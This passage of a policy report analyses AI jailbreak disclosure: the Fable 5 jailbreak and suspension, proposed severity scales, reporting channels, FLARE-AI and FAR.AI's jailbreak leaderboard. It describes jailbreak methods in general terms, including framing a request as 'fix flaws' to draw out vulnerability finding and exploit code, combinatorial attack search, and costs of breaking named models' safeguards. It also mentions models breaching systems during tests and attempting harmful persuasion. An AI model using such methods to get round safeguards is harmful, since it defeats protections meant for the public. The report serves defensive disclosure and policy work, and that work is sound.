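The danger does not simply rise from the top of the table to the bottom, because a working prompt may stop working after one update, while a method remains useful on the next model. The refusal direction was a method whose effects spread far beyond the 13 models in the original paper. For this reason Shevlane and Dafoe advise judging a line of research by what it may lead to rather than by the weaknesses of one paper. Some people thought GPT-2 was harmless for propaganda because its text was hard to direct, but later models began to remove that obstacle.

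Summary results are usually the safest to release. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* would allow the release of totals, system versions, broad categories of attack, scoring methods, uncertainty and sanitized examples. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* plans to withhold its templates for generating content but may release aggregate measurements after review. But even a summary can give away a simple attack. For example, if translating a request into a certain language defeats a safeguard, naming the category reveals the whole attack.

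Withholding a full map achieves little if anyone can remake it for $15, which is what the map of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost. For a well-defended hosted model, the timing of publication matters most, because researchers can publish the map with much less risk once the developer has repaired the failures. Others can then study what the failures had in common. Waiting doesn't reduce the risk in this way for an open-weight model, because people keep using old copies.

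The case for publishing working prompts is the narrowest. The developer needs them most and can receive them privately. Other researchers may need some examples to check a judge, but prompts that no longer work on any current model would often be enough for that if published with the original replies.

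## The Fable 5 jailbreak report and the severity scales that followed

People can disagree sharply about how serious a jailbreak is, and so about how much caution it calls for. In June 2026 the US government responded to a jailbreak report about Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest public model, by restricting access to the model on national security grounds. Anthropic considered the finding minor. The dispute kept Fable 5 off the market for more than two weeks and prompted Anthropic and several partners to start drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks.

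### From launch to suspension and return

On June 9 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organizations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) ranks Mythos 5 above every other model, and above all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software flaws. Without the safeguards, Fable 5's users would have had the same ability.

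At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a government order under export controls, the rules that limit foreign access to sensitive technology. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from accessing either model, wherever they lived. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, the company disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

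On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable 5 began to return worldwide the next day. Bove (2026) called the outcome "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wrote that officials had worked closely with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

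The main technical change was a new classifier that screens the model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic trained it to recognize the technique in the report and says it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than before.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix as a single filter tuned to one technique, so readers could easily overinterpret the 99% figure. Rainbow Teaming showed that a repaired model can refuse nearly all of a known set of prompts and still fail often on prompts found by a new search.

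The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If they thought that about the old ones, the new classifier alone can hardly explain why the government lifted the controls. The government may have given as much weight to Anthropic's promises to give officials earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, to notify them quickly of significant jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

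### What Amazon's researchers found

The report came from researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner that sells access to Claude through its cloud service. Their prompts got past Fable 5's safeguards and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, says the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. If that is right, the purpose the user gave was the feature that mattered. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so a request to fix flaws can produce much the same information as a request to find them.

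How the report reached the government is less clear. Anthropic wrote only that the government "became aware" of it, and did not say who passed it on or whether Amazon had told Anthropic first. By June 12, Anthropic had received only verbal evidence from officials and was relying on a report it believed to be the basis of the order.

Anthropic's June 12 statement described a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities and did not mention exploit code. Its June 30 post mentioned exploit code and added the results of Anthropic's own tests on other models. Three less capable models (Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7) could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

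### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's argument distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak, and the distinction depends on how its classifiers work. Anthropic designed them to block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this buffer the safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Suppose a classifier rates the danger of each request from 0 to 100, and harmful requests nearly always rate above 70. If it blocks everything above 40, the requests between 40 and 70 form the margin. A jailbreak that lowers every rating by 20 points gets a request rated 50 past the classifier, but a ransomware request rated 90 drops only to 70 and is still blocked. A larger margin can therefore make a weak jailbreak less harmful.

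In Anthropic's terms, a minor jailbreak reaches only the margin, or sometimes ambiguous requests. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behavior, and a universal one unlocks a range of them. Anthropic classified every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by June 30 as minor. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, despite thousands of hours of attempts by government, outside and internal teams before launch.

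The table shows what Anthropic wanted the classifiers to block, according to a document that it published after Fable 5 returned.

| Category of request | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, breaking into systems to test them, finding flaws that other models can't | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
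| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Most of what Amazon's researchers obtained fits the third row, as Anthropic maintains, but the exploit demonstration fits the second. Anthropic lists exploit development in that row and makes no exception for exploits that other models could write, although it makes one for flaws that other models could find. At least one reply therefore seems to have gone beyond the margin by Anthropic's own categories. Anthropic could answer that defenders often write a demonstration to confirm that a flaw is real, and that this one gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from Haiku 4.5.

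### Two views of how serious it was

Anthropic argued that a narrow potential jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It added that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt the release of new frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute's experience supports that prediction, because by 2025 its testers had found universal jailbreaks, which are more serious than narrow ones, in every system they had tested.

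The government's reasoning is harder to assess because, according to Anthropic, its letter gave no specific details of the concern. But Anthropic's own description of the model gives grounds for alarm. Fable 5 had one of the most powerful hacking abilities in the world, and someone had got past its three-day-old safeguards with a simple request. An official could reasonably treat the bypass as evidence about the safeguards, whatever the first few results were.

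Anthropic's comparison with other models doesn't fully answer this worry. It shows that the flaws in the report were easy to find, but that may only be because the jailbreak was tried on code with easy flaws. It doesn't show whether the same technique would have made Fable 5 find flaws that only Mythos 5 could find, which matters more. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability but doesn't describe a test on harder code. Such a test would have been quick to run, since Anthropic could have used Mythos 5 to identify suitable code.

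On the published evidence, Anthropic was probably right about the results in the report, and the government had good reason to ask for more testing. Neither point justifies disabling the model for everyone, which neither side seems to have wanted. The order covered only foreign nationals, but the shutdown extended to everyone because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals.

Fable 5 did well in later testing by FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers. FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts, but that defeating those of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI published these results on July 29, after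 Anthropic had added the new classifier, so they don't establish how strong Fable 5's safeguards were in June.

This is compatible with the red-team study described earlier, in which tree search succeeded on 5.0% of forbidden goals for Fable 5, because the two tests measured different things. A model can fail on scattered requests even when attackers have no easy method that works reliably.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

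Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. Without one, developers don't know which reports to handle first and governments don't know when to act. Anthropic began work on a framework for rating severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the first draft on July 3.

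The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Other widely available tools can do the same | The output significantly speeds up the work of experts |
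| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work | It is already public, or might as well be |

The first axis, capability gain, depends on how much the output helps someone who already knows how to hack, while the third, ease of weaponization, depends on how much skill with language models the attack requires. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain because the attacker then needs the expertise to sort good results from bad.

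The scores combine as follows:

1. The assessor scores capability gain from 0 to 4. If it is 0, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and the scoring stops.
2. Otherwise, the assessor scores the other three axes and adds up all four numbers.
3. The total determines a provisional level.
4. The assessor may raise that level but may not lower it.

Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise a jailbreak's severity rating. A narrow jailbreak might produce one exceptionally dangerous result, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. The developer might have no quick way to block the technique. Or the jailbreak might become much more dangerous when combined with other unfixed findings.

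The appendix uses the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to discover Log4Shell that month, when (by assumption) no other tool could find it, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. If the same jailbreak led a model to find Log4Shell today, the gain would be zero, because the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it. The jailbreak would drop to CJS-0 even though the model had done the same thing.

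By this logic, Amazon's finding would also be CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that other public models could do everything in the report. The assessor would stop before considering how easy the technique was or how many other tasks it worked on. Someone who suspected that the technique could unlock more than the report contained would score the gain higher and go on to those questions. With the scale, the two sides would have seen where they disagreed, but they would still have needed the test on harder code to settle it.

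Because the draft measures the gain from a jailbreak against other tools, it could give a score of zero to jailbreaks of two rival models with the same dangerous ability. If each jailbroken model counts as a tool that attackers already have, neither jailbreak adds anything. The draft would be stronger if it stated whether other models count with their safeguards working or broken. FAR.AI's results suggest that this could matter in practice, given how little it took to break two of the four models tested.

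The rules for discoverability can also conflict. They give the full score to a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public, and zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. If a technique meets both conditions, the full score seems right, because the reporter's silence does not stop others from finding it.

### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

In November 2026 the work moved to the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by its six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum already ran a system for members to share information about threats. Ferreira (2026) reported on November 10, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, that the Forum had proposed its own rating system. Ferreira compared it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard scale for software flaws.

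The Forum's scale differs most clearly from Anthropic's draft in its backers, which include Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic did not name either company among its partners in June. If all six companies used the scale, a government could compare reports about different models. The two scales seem to cover similar criteria. Ferreira lists capability gains, scope and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy, which correspond to the first three of Anthropic's axes. Ferreira does not list discoverability, another of Anthropic's axes, but the Forum's scale may still include it.

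One argument for removing discoverability is that its score changes when somebody publishes the technique, even though the model stays the same. Without it, a rating would describe the jailbreak more than the state of public knowledge, but would be a poorer guide to how urgently the developer must act.

### Rating a sensitivity map

Researchers might publish a behavioral sensitivity map of a leading model that lists which features of a prompt weaken the safeguards against hacking requests, and by how much, but contains no working jailbreak. Under a literal reading of Anthropic's draft, the map would score CJS-0. The map itself unlocks nothing, so its capability gain is zero and the scoring stops at the first step.

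That result misses most of how the map helps an attacker. In the worked search at the start of this report, a map cut the average number of tries from 98 to 2, even though it contained no prompts. A map's effect appears in the scores of the jailbreaks people build with it. The table gives invented scores for one such jailbreak and assumes, for simplicity, that every axis runs from 0 to 4.

| Axis | Jailbreak found without the map | Jailbreak found with the map |
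|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 |
| Breadth | 1 | 2 |
| Ease of weaponization | 1 | 2 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 10 |

Capability gain stays the same because the map does not make the model better at hacking. Breadth can rise if the map shows that one combination of features weakens the safeguards across several kinds of request, since an attacker would then build on it. Ease rises if the map leads to wording that needs fewer retries. Discoverability changes the most, because a search that once took a specialist months might now take an amateur an afternoon.

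The draft's third reason for raising a level, the combination of a jailbreak with other findings, could cover some of this. An assessor could count the map as one of those findings and raise the rating of an already reported jailbreak. But the map's main danger lies in jailbreaks that nobody has reported yet, and the scale has no way to rate those.

Before publishing a sensitivity map, a researcher could measure how much it helps attackers. Two teams of similar skill would attack the same model with the same number of queries, but only one team would have the map. An assessor who didn't know which team had it would score the jailbreaks they found, and the difference in scores would estimate the map's effect. The test would need several pairs of teams, since one lucky find could decide the result for a single pair. The developer would have to agree to the test or run it.

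A rating of zero is reasonable for many published maps. Newer tools can do anything a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo can do for a hacker, and do it better, so a map of that model's failures adds little. The same kind of map of Fable 5 could deserve a high rating, because the model behind the safeguards matters as much as the detail in the map.

Anthropic's scale has two other gaps. It covers only hacking, so it can't rate a map of failures on requests about biological weapons. It also measures breadth by tasks and targets, not by how many models a technique works on. 0din.ai, which pays researchers for reports of AI flaws, has a separate scale that does include the number of models. The first dimension in *Jailbreak Evaluation* is "model impact radius", which would suit a map of failures that several models share.

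### What CVSS experience suggests

CVSS scores software flaws from 0 to 10, based on how easily someone could exploit them and how much damage would follow. Security teams use the scores to decide which flaws to fix first. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, a US non-profit, owns CVSS, which is now in version 4.0. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in two decades of CVSS and in two newer systems, EPSS and SSVC, which respond to weaknesses in CVSS.

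One weakness of severity scales is that they can rate a flaw as severe even if no attacker ever exploits it. The basic CVSS score describes how bad exploitation would be, but many teams have treated it as a measure of risk. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead uses records of past attacks to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days. Anthropic's last two axes are meant to capture likelihood, but they rely on an assessor's judgment. To build an equivalent of EPSS for jailbreaks, developers would need to pool records of the jailbreaks that real attackers try against their models.

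SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) replaces the score with a series of questions that end in a decision, such as whether to act immediately or wait for the next routine update. Different organizations can reach different decisions about the same flaw. This is useful for the Fable 5 case, where Anthropic had to decide how soon to block the technique and the government had to decide whether the model should stay available. Even if both had agreed on CJS-1 or CJS-3, neither could have based its decision on that rating without a further rule about what each level requires. Anthropic has stated such a rule only for the most severe class, for which it would begin deploying fixes as soon as it confirmed the severity.

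Intigriti, a company that runs programs for reporting flaws, thinks that CVSS still suits many security findings in AI systems, but that safety problems need an approach specific to each customer. The same jailbreak could be a nuisance in a recipe chatbot but dangerous in an agent with access to a hospital's network. Anthropic's scale rates the jailbreak of a model and barely covers the products that other companies build on it.

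Adding up the axis scores can also give very different jailbreaks the same provisional level. If each axis again runs from 0 to 4, a jailbreak with a capability gain of 4 and scores of 1, 1 and 0 on the other axes totals 6, as does one with a gain of 1 and scores of 1, 2 and 2. Both get the same level, although the first gives experts serious help with severe consequences and the second gives slight help to anyone who looks for it.

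A sum does make sense under one condition. If danger is roughly the product of the gain, the breadth, the ease and the chance of discovery, then

log(danger) = log(gain) + log(breadth) + log(ease) + log(chance of discovery)

and adding scores is correct as long as one point means the same multiplication on every axis. Anthropic describes the levels as exponential, which fits this picture, but it offers no evidence that a point of breadth and a point of discoverability multiply the danger equally. Publishing the four separate scores next to the level would let readers see which kind of jailbreak they were dealing with. CVSS scores come with a similar breakdown.

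Assessors may raise a level but never lower it, so they can correct the rating of the first jailbreak in the example but must leave the second overrated. Caution is a sensible default for a safety scale, but overrating also does harm, as Anthropic's customers discovered in June. A scale whose levels can only be raised will tend to produce more high ratings than the evidence supports.

### Who assigns the score

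Every step requires judgment, so the rating can depend on who assigns it. A developer whose product might be taken off the market has a reason to rate a jailbreak low. A researcher who wants recognition or a reward has a reason to rate it high, and a government agency may also rate it high if it fears being blamed for a missed danger more than for a false alarm.

Developers currently have the most control over how a jailbreak's severity is judged and when it is fixed. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which has contacts at many of the companies, and describes its experience in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Developers listen to FAR.AI's reports, but they dispute the severity, set their own timetable for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. A shared scale would at least require a developer to say which axis it disagreed about, but it would not give the person reporting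 the jailbreak any way to appeal.

Moving the scale to the Frontier Model Forum spreads control among six companies but includes no one from outside the industry. Amazon, which found the Fable 5 jailbreak, and Anthropic, which developed the model, are both members. Shared control may discourage any one company from skewing the scale in its own favor, but all six would benefit from lenient ratings.

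CAISI is the most obvious candidate for a second opinion, since it tested Fable 5's safeguards and has no product to sell. But its independence is also limited, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which withdrew the export controls and approved the model's return. It would be better for the developer and an outside tester to each score a report before seeing the other's scores, then publish both sets once a fix is in place. Large, repeated differences would show whether the developer was too lenient or the axes were too vague to apply consistently.

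## How jailbreaks and other model flaws are reported

A severity rating helps only if the report reaches someone who can act on it. Software companies and researchers developed a process for handling such reports decades ago, and most proposals for AI start from it. That process doesn't suit language models well, and it suits a map of many failures even less than it suits a single jailbreak.

### Coordinated disclosure in software

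In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program reports it privately to the program's maker. The researcher then keeps the flaw secret for an agreed period, traditionally a few months, while the company writes a patch. After that, the researcher publishes the details so that users know to install the patch and other researchers can learn from the mistake.

If a flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can manage the process, as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done since 1988. It receives reports, arranges repairs with the affected companies and publishes an advisory once the fixes are out. Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training program MATS, stress that no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely under this system.

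*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that disclosure by outsiders improved security and led companies to release patches much sooner. The disclosure deadline probably explains a good part of this, because a company that knows when attackers will learn of a flaw has a strong reason to fix it first.

### What changes when the flaw is in a model

A software flaw can usually be reproduced whenever the conditions for it are right, but a jailbreak may work only some of the time. If a jailbreak works on 5% of tries, a developer who tries it 20 times has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of never seeing it work, and could conclude in good faith that the report was wrong. For the same reason, 20 failed tries after a repair would not prove that the repair worked. A useful report therefore has to give a success rate and the number of tries behind it. The developer of a hosted model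 can also change it without telling users, so a flaw may disappear before anyone but the reporter has seen it.

One flaw can affect many developers. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) describes a simple prompt that got ChatGPT to produce graphic images and then worked on SpaceXAI's Grok. Developers who learn of a problem at the same time may still announce it at different times. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that the testing company Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in late July that their models had breached systems during its tests. Irregular considered this a single issue, but the four companies announced it separately, and Google went last. The issue was not a jailbreak, but if it had been, attackers who read the first announcement could have spent weeks trying the same thing on the other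 companies' models.

A repair may be partial, as the earlier retraining experiments showed, and it may not last. FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that OpenAI and Google made fixes after FAR.AI shared a test of whether models would try to persuade people of harmful ideas. Google's fix improved Gemini 2.5 Pro. But when FAR.AI tested the next generation for *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Gemini 3 Pro hardly ever refused, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion less than 10% of the time. Other software can regress in this way too, but a company can keep a test for the old flaw and run it on every new version. A developer can do the same with a model only if the test covers the behavior and not just the prompts in the original report.

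With an open-weight model, a period of secrecy can protect only the next release, because people keep the copies they have already downloaded.

### Where a researcher can send a jailbreak

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave reviewed the options for reporting model flaws and found few good ones. The table gives their description of the terms. A bounty program pays outsiders for the flaws they report.

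| Developer | Route for reporting a jailbreak | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty program for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | Researchers must apply and sign an agreement that keeps all prompts, replies and findings confidential |
| Anthropic | Bounty program for CBRN weapons | Researchers must apply and may not disclose even repaired jailbreaks without consent |
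| Anthropic | Program for hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Open to anyone, unpaid and without a confidentiality agreement; researchers may publish once they have agreed on timing and may tell other developers |
| Google | Feedback button and legal complaint form inside the product | No place to describe the method and no promise of action |
| SpaceXAI | Email address for safety problems | Outside the company's bounty program |
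| Meta | None listed | Excludes jailbreaks from its program for reporting flaws |

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Google justifies its policy by saying that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so a program built for quick patches is unsuitable. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. Both could be right about different jailbreaks. But a developer is better off knowing about a weakness even if it takes a year to repair, and a thumbs-down button is poorly suited to explaining how a universal jailbreak works.

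Barton-Cooper and Gleave object most to the confidentiality agreements. Researchers who sign one may be unable to tell a government about a flaw or warn a second developer whose model shares it. Those who refuse to sign have nowhere safe to report a CBRN jailbreak, and some post their findings on social media instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would still keep full prompts and harmful replies secret, but would let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed.

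They suspect that Anthropic is more open about hacking than about weapons because the suspension of Fable 5 put it under pressure, not because the risks differ. Another possible reason is that a company can patch a software flaw that a jailbroken model has exposed, whereas instructions for a biological weapon stay dangerous after the developer has repaired the model. That justifies keeping the model's replies secret permanently, but not hiding that a jailbreak existed or how long the repair took.

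Legal liability may also discourage developers from answering reports of flaws, because a written record that a company knew about a danger could help someone sue it for negligence later. Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer no direct evidence that this explains any particular failure to answer, and outsiders couldn't tell it apart from a failure caused by an understaffed safety team.

Besides narrower agreements, they want developers to accept reports all year, publish their criteria for judging severity, and routinely share jailbreaks with each other. In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse modeled on CERT/CC. It would receive and grade reports, tell every affected developer and relevant government body at once, and set a deadline for repairs. Afterwards, it would help researchers publish and pay them from a fund the developers supply. It would also publish each model's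 average repair time, which outsiders currently cannot find out.

Both authors test models themselves, so they would gain from programs that paid more and were more open. Their account of the obstacles is based partly on their own experience, but the confidentiality terms they quote come from the developers.

### FLARE-AI, one report for many recipients

A clearinghouse would need reports in a common format. FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) is an open-source system meant to provide that format. Its developers released a demonstration version on July 1, 2026.

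*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) summarizes the two years of proposals and trials that preceded FLARE-AI. Researchers in the group first argued that people who test AI in good faith deserve legal protection, and that coordinated disclosure should cover safety problems as well as security flaws. They then tested these ideas with hundreds of participants at DEF CON, a hacker convention, where reports had to be supported with statistics and an independent panel settled disputes. In 2025 Longpre and others drew on this experience to propose infrastructure and good practice for outsiders who report flaws. FLARE-AI takes its broad definition of a flaw from that proposal and accepts reports of anything from a biased answer to a stolen model.

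Before building FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems. Only three let people report anonymously, nine had some path to public disclosure, and eight shared reports or coordinated with other organizations. The table compares some of these systems with FLARE-AI. The last column shows how many kinds of information each form collects, such as the system affected, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the people harmed.

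| Reporting form | Required fields | Total fields | Kinds of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (through Bugcrowd) | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Anthropic (through HackerOne) | 5 | 9–20 | 10 |
| Google | 8–9 | 10–12 | 12 |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | 13 |
| MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI | 15 | 53 | 19 |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | 22 |

People who report flaws want a short form, and people who receive reports want detail. FLARE-AI's developers tried to satisfy both by showing only the questions that apply. It works like this:

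1. The reporter answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form stops and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.
2. The other two answers determine whether the case is an incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard, and so which questions follow.
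3. The reporter identifies the system and describes the flaw and its effects. Optional fields cover the steps to reproduce it, statistical evidence, and any plan to publish.
4. The software produces a report that other programs can read and suggests recipients, including developers, CERT/CC and public databases of AI incidents.
5. The reporter downloads the report and chooses who should get it. FLARE-AI does not store a copy by default.

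The paper includes a sample report about an attack that recovered part of the weights of several OpenAI models through ordinary customer access. The report rates the severity as high, notes that the attacker needs only black-box access, outlines the method, and says the researcher intends to publish within 30 days. With these details, OpenAI staff could immediately see how urgent the problem was. Of the existing forms, only those of CERT/CC and Google ask whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to.

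Longpre and colleagues evaluated the design of the FLARE-AI form by consulting 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some were security researchers who used early versions to report real flaws they had already found. They found some terms ambiguous and wanted an "unknown" option, and the form's developers fixed both problems. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads people to report more flaws or AI developers to repair them sooner, and Longpre and colleagues leave this to future work.

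Delivery is also incomplete, since only a few organizations had agreed at launch to receive reports directly. Zhu and colleagues estimate that informing a dozen organizations separately can take a day or more of filling in forms, so full delivery would save a lot of effort. It would not have helped Barton-Cooper much, because he had already found an address and sent a detailed report but received no answer. A researcher bound by a confidentiality agreement could not use the list of recipients either.

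### Legal duties and legal protection

US and EU disclosure rules mostly apply to organizations that receive reports. According to Longpre and colleagues, US civilian agencies and federal technology contractors must have policies for handling reported vulnerabilities. In the EU, the NIS 2 Directive puts a similar duty on operators of critical infrastructure, and the Cyber Resilience Act puts one on software manufacturers. These rules come from conventional security, and it is unclear whether a harmful chatbot answer counts as a vulnerability under them.

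Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires reports of incidents involving high-risk AI systems. An "incident" usually means an event that has already caused harm, so a duty to report incidents would not normally cover a jailbreak that a researcher finds and keeps private. FLARE-AI does not prepare reports in the form that EU regulators need.

The people who find flaws have weaker protection. A safe harbor is a promise or rule that shields good-faith researchers from legal action if they follow certain conditions. US copyright rules include limited exemptions for security research on protected systems, but breaking copy protection is rarely a tester's main worry. To find a jailbreak, a tester has to ask for forbidden material, which breaches the developer's terms of use. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that a company's safe harbor may not apply, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from the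 security programs that offer it. A developer could remove most of this uncertainty by extending its safe harbor to jailbreaks, without waiting for a new law.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Researchers who report a flaw must decide how much to tell the public. In its July 2026 leaderboard, FAR.AI named the models it tested and gave a price for breaking each one, but withheld the details of the attacks.

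For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, and wrote software that can combine them in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random and had one experienced tester choose another 500. The requests covered hacking and four kinds of weapons: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and explosive.

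The team tried every candidate jailbreak on eight requests per subject and kept those that worked on at least half. It then tested the remaining candidates on 24 new requests, applied the same threshold, and tested those that passed on all 72 requests for the subject. A candidate that worked on at least 75% of the 72 counted as universal. This meaning is narrower than usual, because a jailbreak could qualify by working on a single subject.

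| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks among the expert's 500 | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would spend. A zero doesn't rule out a working attack. If 0.3% of all combinations worked on Fable 5, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. The team also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, such as PAIR and TAP. According to Gleave and Barton-Cooper, by August 3 someone had found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

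The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. In a check against human labels, the automatic judges counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. If those rates held for every candidate jailbreak, one would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%.

The expert's results also suggest how much an attacker gains from knowing what tends to work. On Gemini, random search needed about 56 candidates for each universal jailbreak, while the expert needed about two. On Grok, random search needed about 16 and the expert about 1.3. Knowledge therefore saved more tries on Gemini, the better-defended model, as expected from the worked search at the start of this report. These results only roughly indicate what a map is worth, since they come from a single expert who relied on general experience and did not tailor the attacks to either model.

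### What FAR.AI withheld

The leaderboard report contains a real sensitivity map. For individual techniques, Timm and colleagues calculated how much more often random candidates succeeded with the technique than without it. Because they had chosen the techniques independently and at random, this difference is the average effect defined at the start of the report. They published some of these effects in a chart, which shows that the expert favored techniques with positive effects and avoided those that did little or made success less likely. They replaced the names of the techniques with numbers, so readers can't tell which ones the expert favored or avoided.

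FAR.AI gave the developers an unredacted version before publication so that they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. Governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can request this version. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* adds that FAR.AI withheld some attacks from the test.

Removing the names probably stops casual attackers, but someone with money could recover the names. Running the 1,000 random candidates on Grok 4.5 would cost roughly $3,700, based on the published cost of $58 for each of 63 jailbreaks. The attacker would also have to assemble a similar set of techniques. That takes work but little secret knowledge, since most of the techniques came from papers, code repositories and forums.

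Naming the models probably helped attackers more than the numbered chart did. Anyone who wants help with hacking can now see that Grok 4.5 was the weakest of the four and that FAR.AI put the cost of breaking it for that purpose at $24. FAR.AI accepted this risk in the hope that public comparison would push the developers of weaker models to improve. It argues that they can, because other companies already use the defenses they lack.

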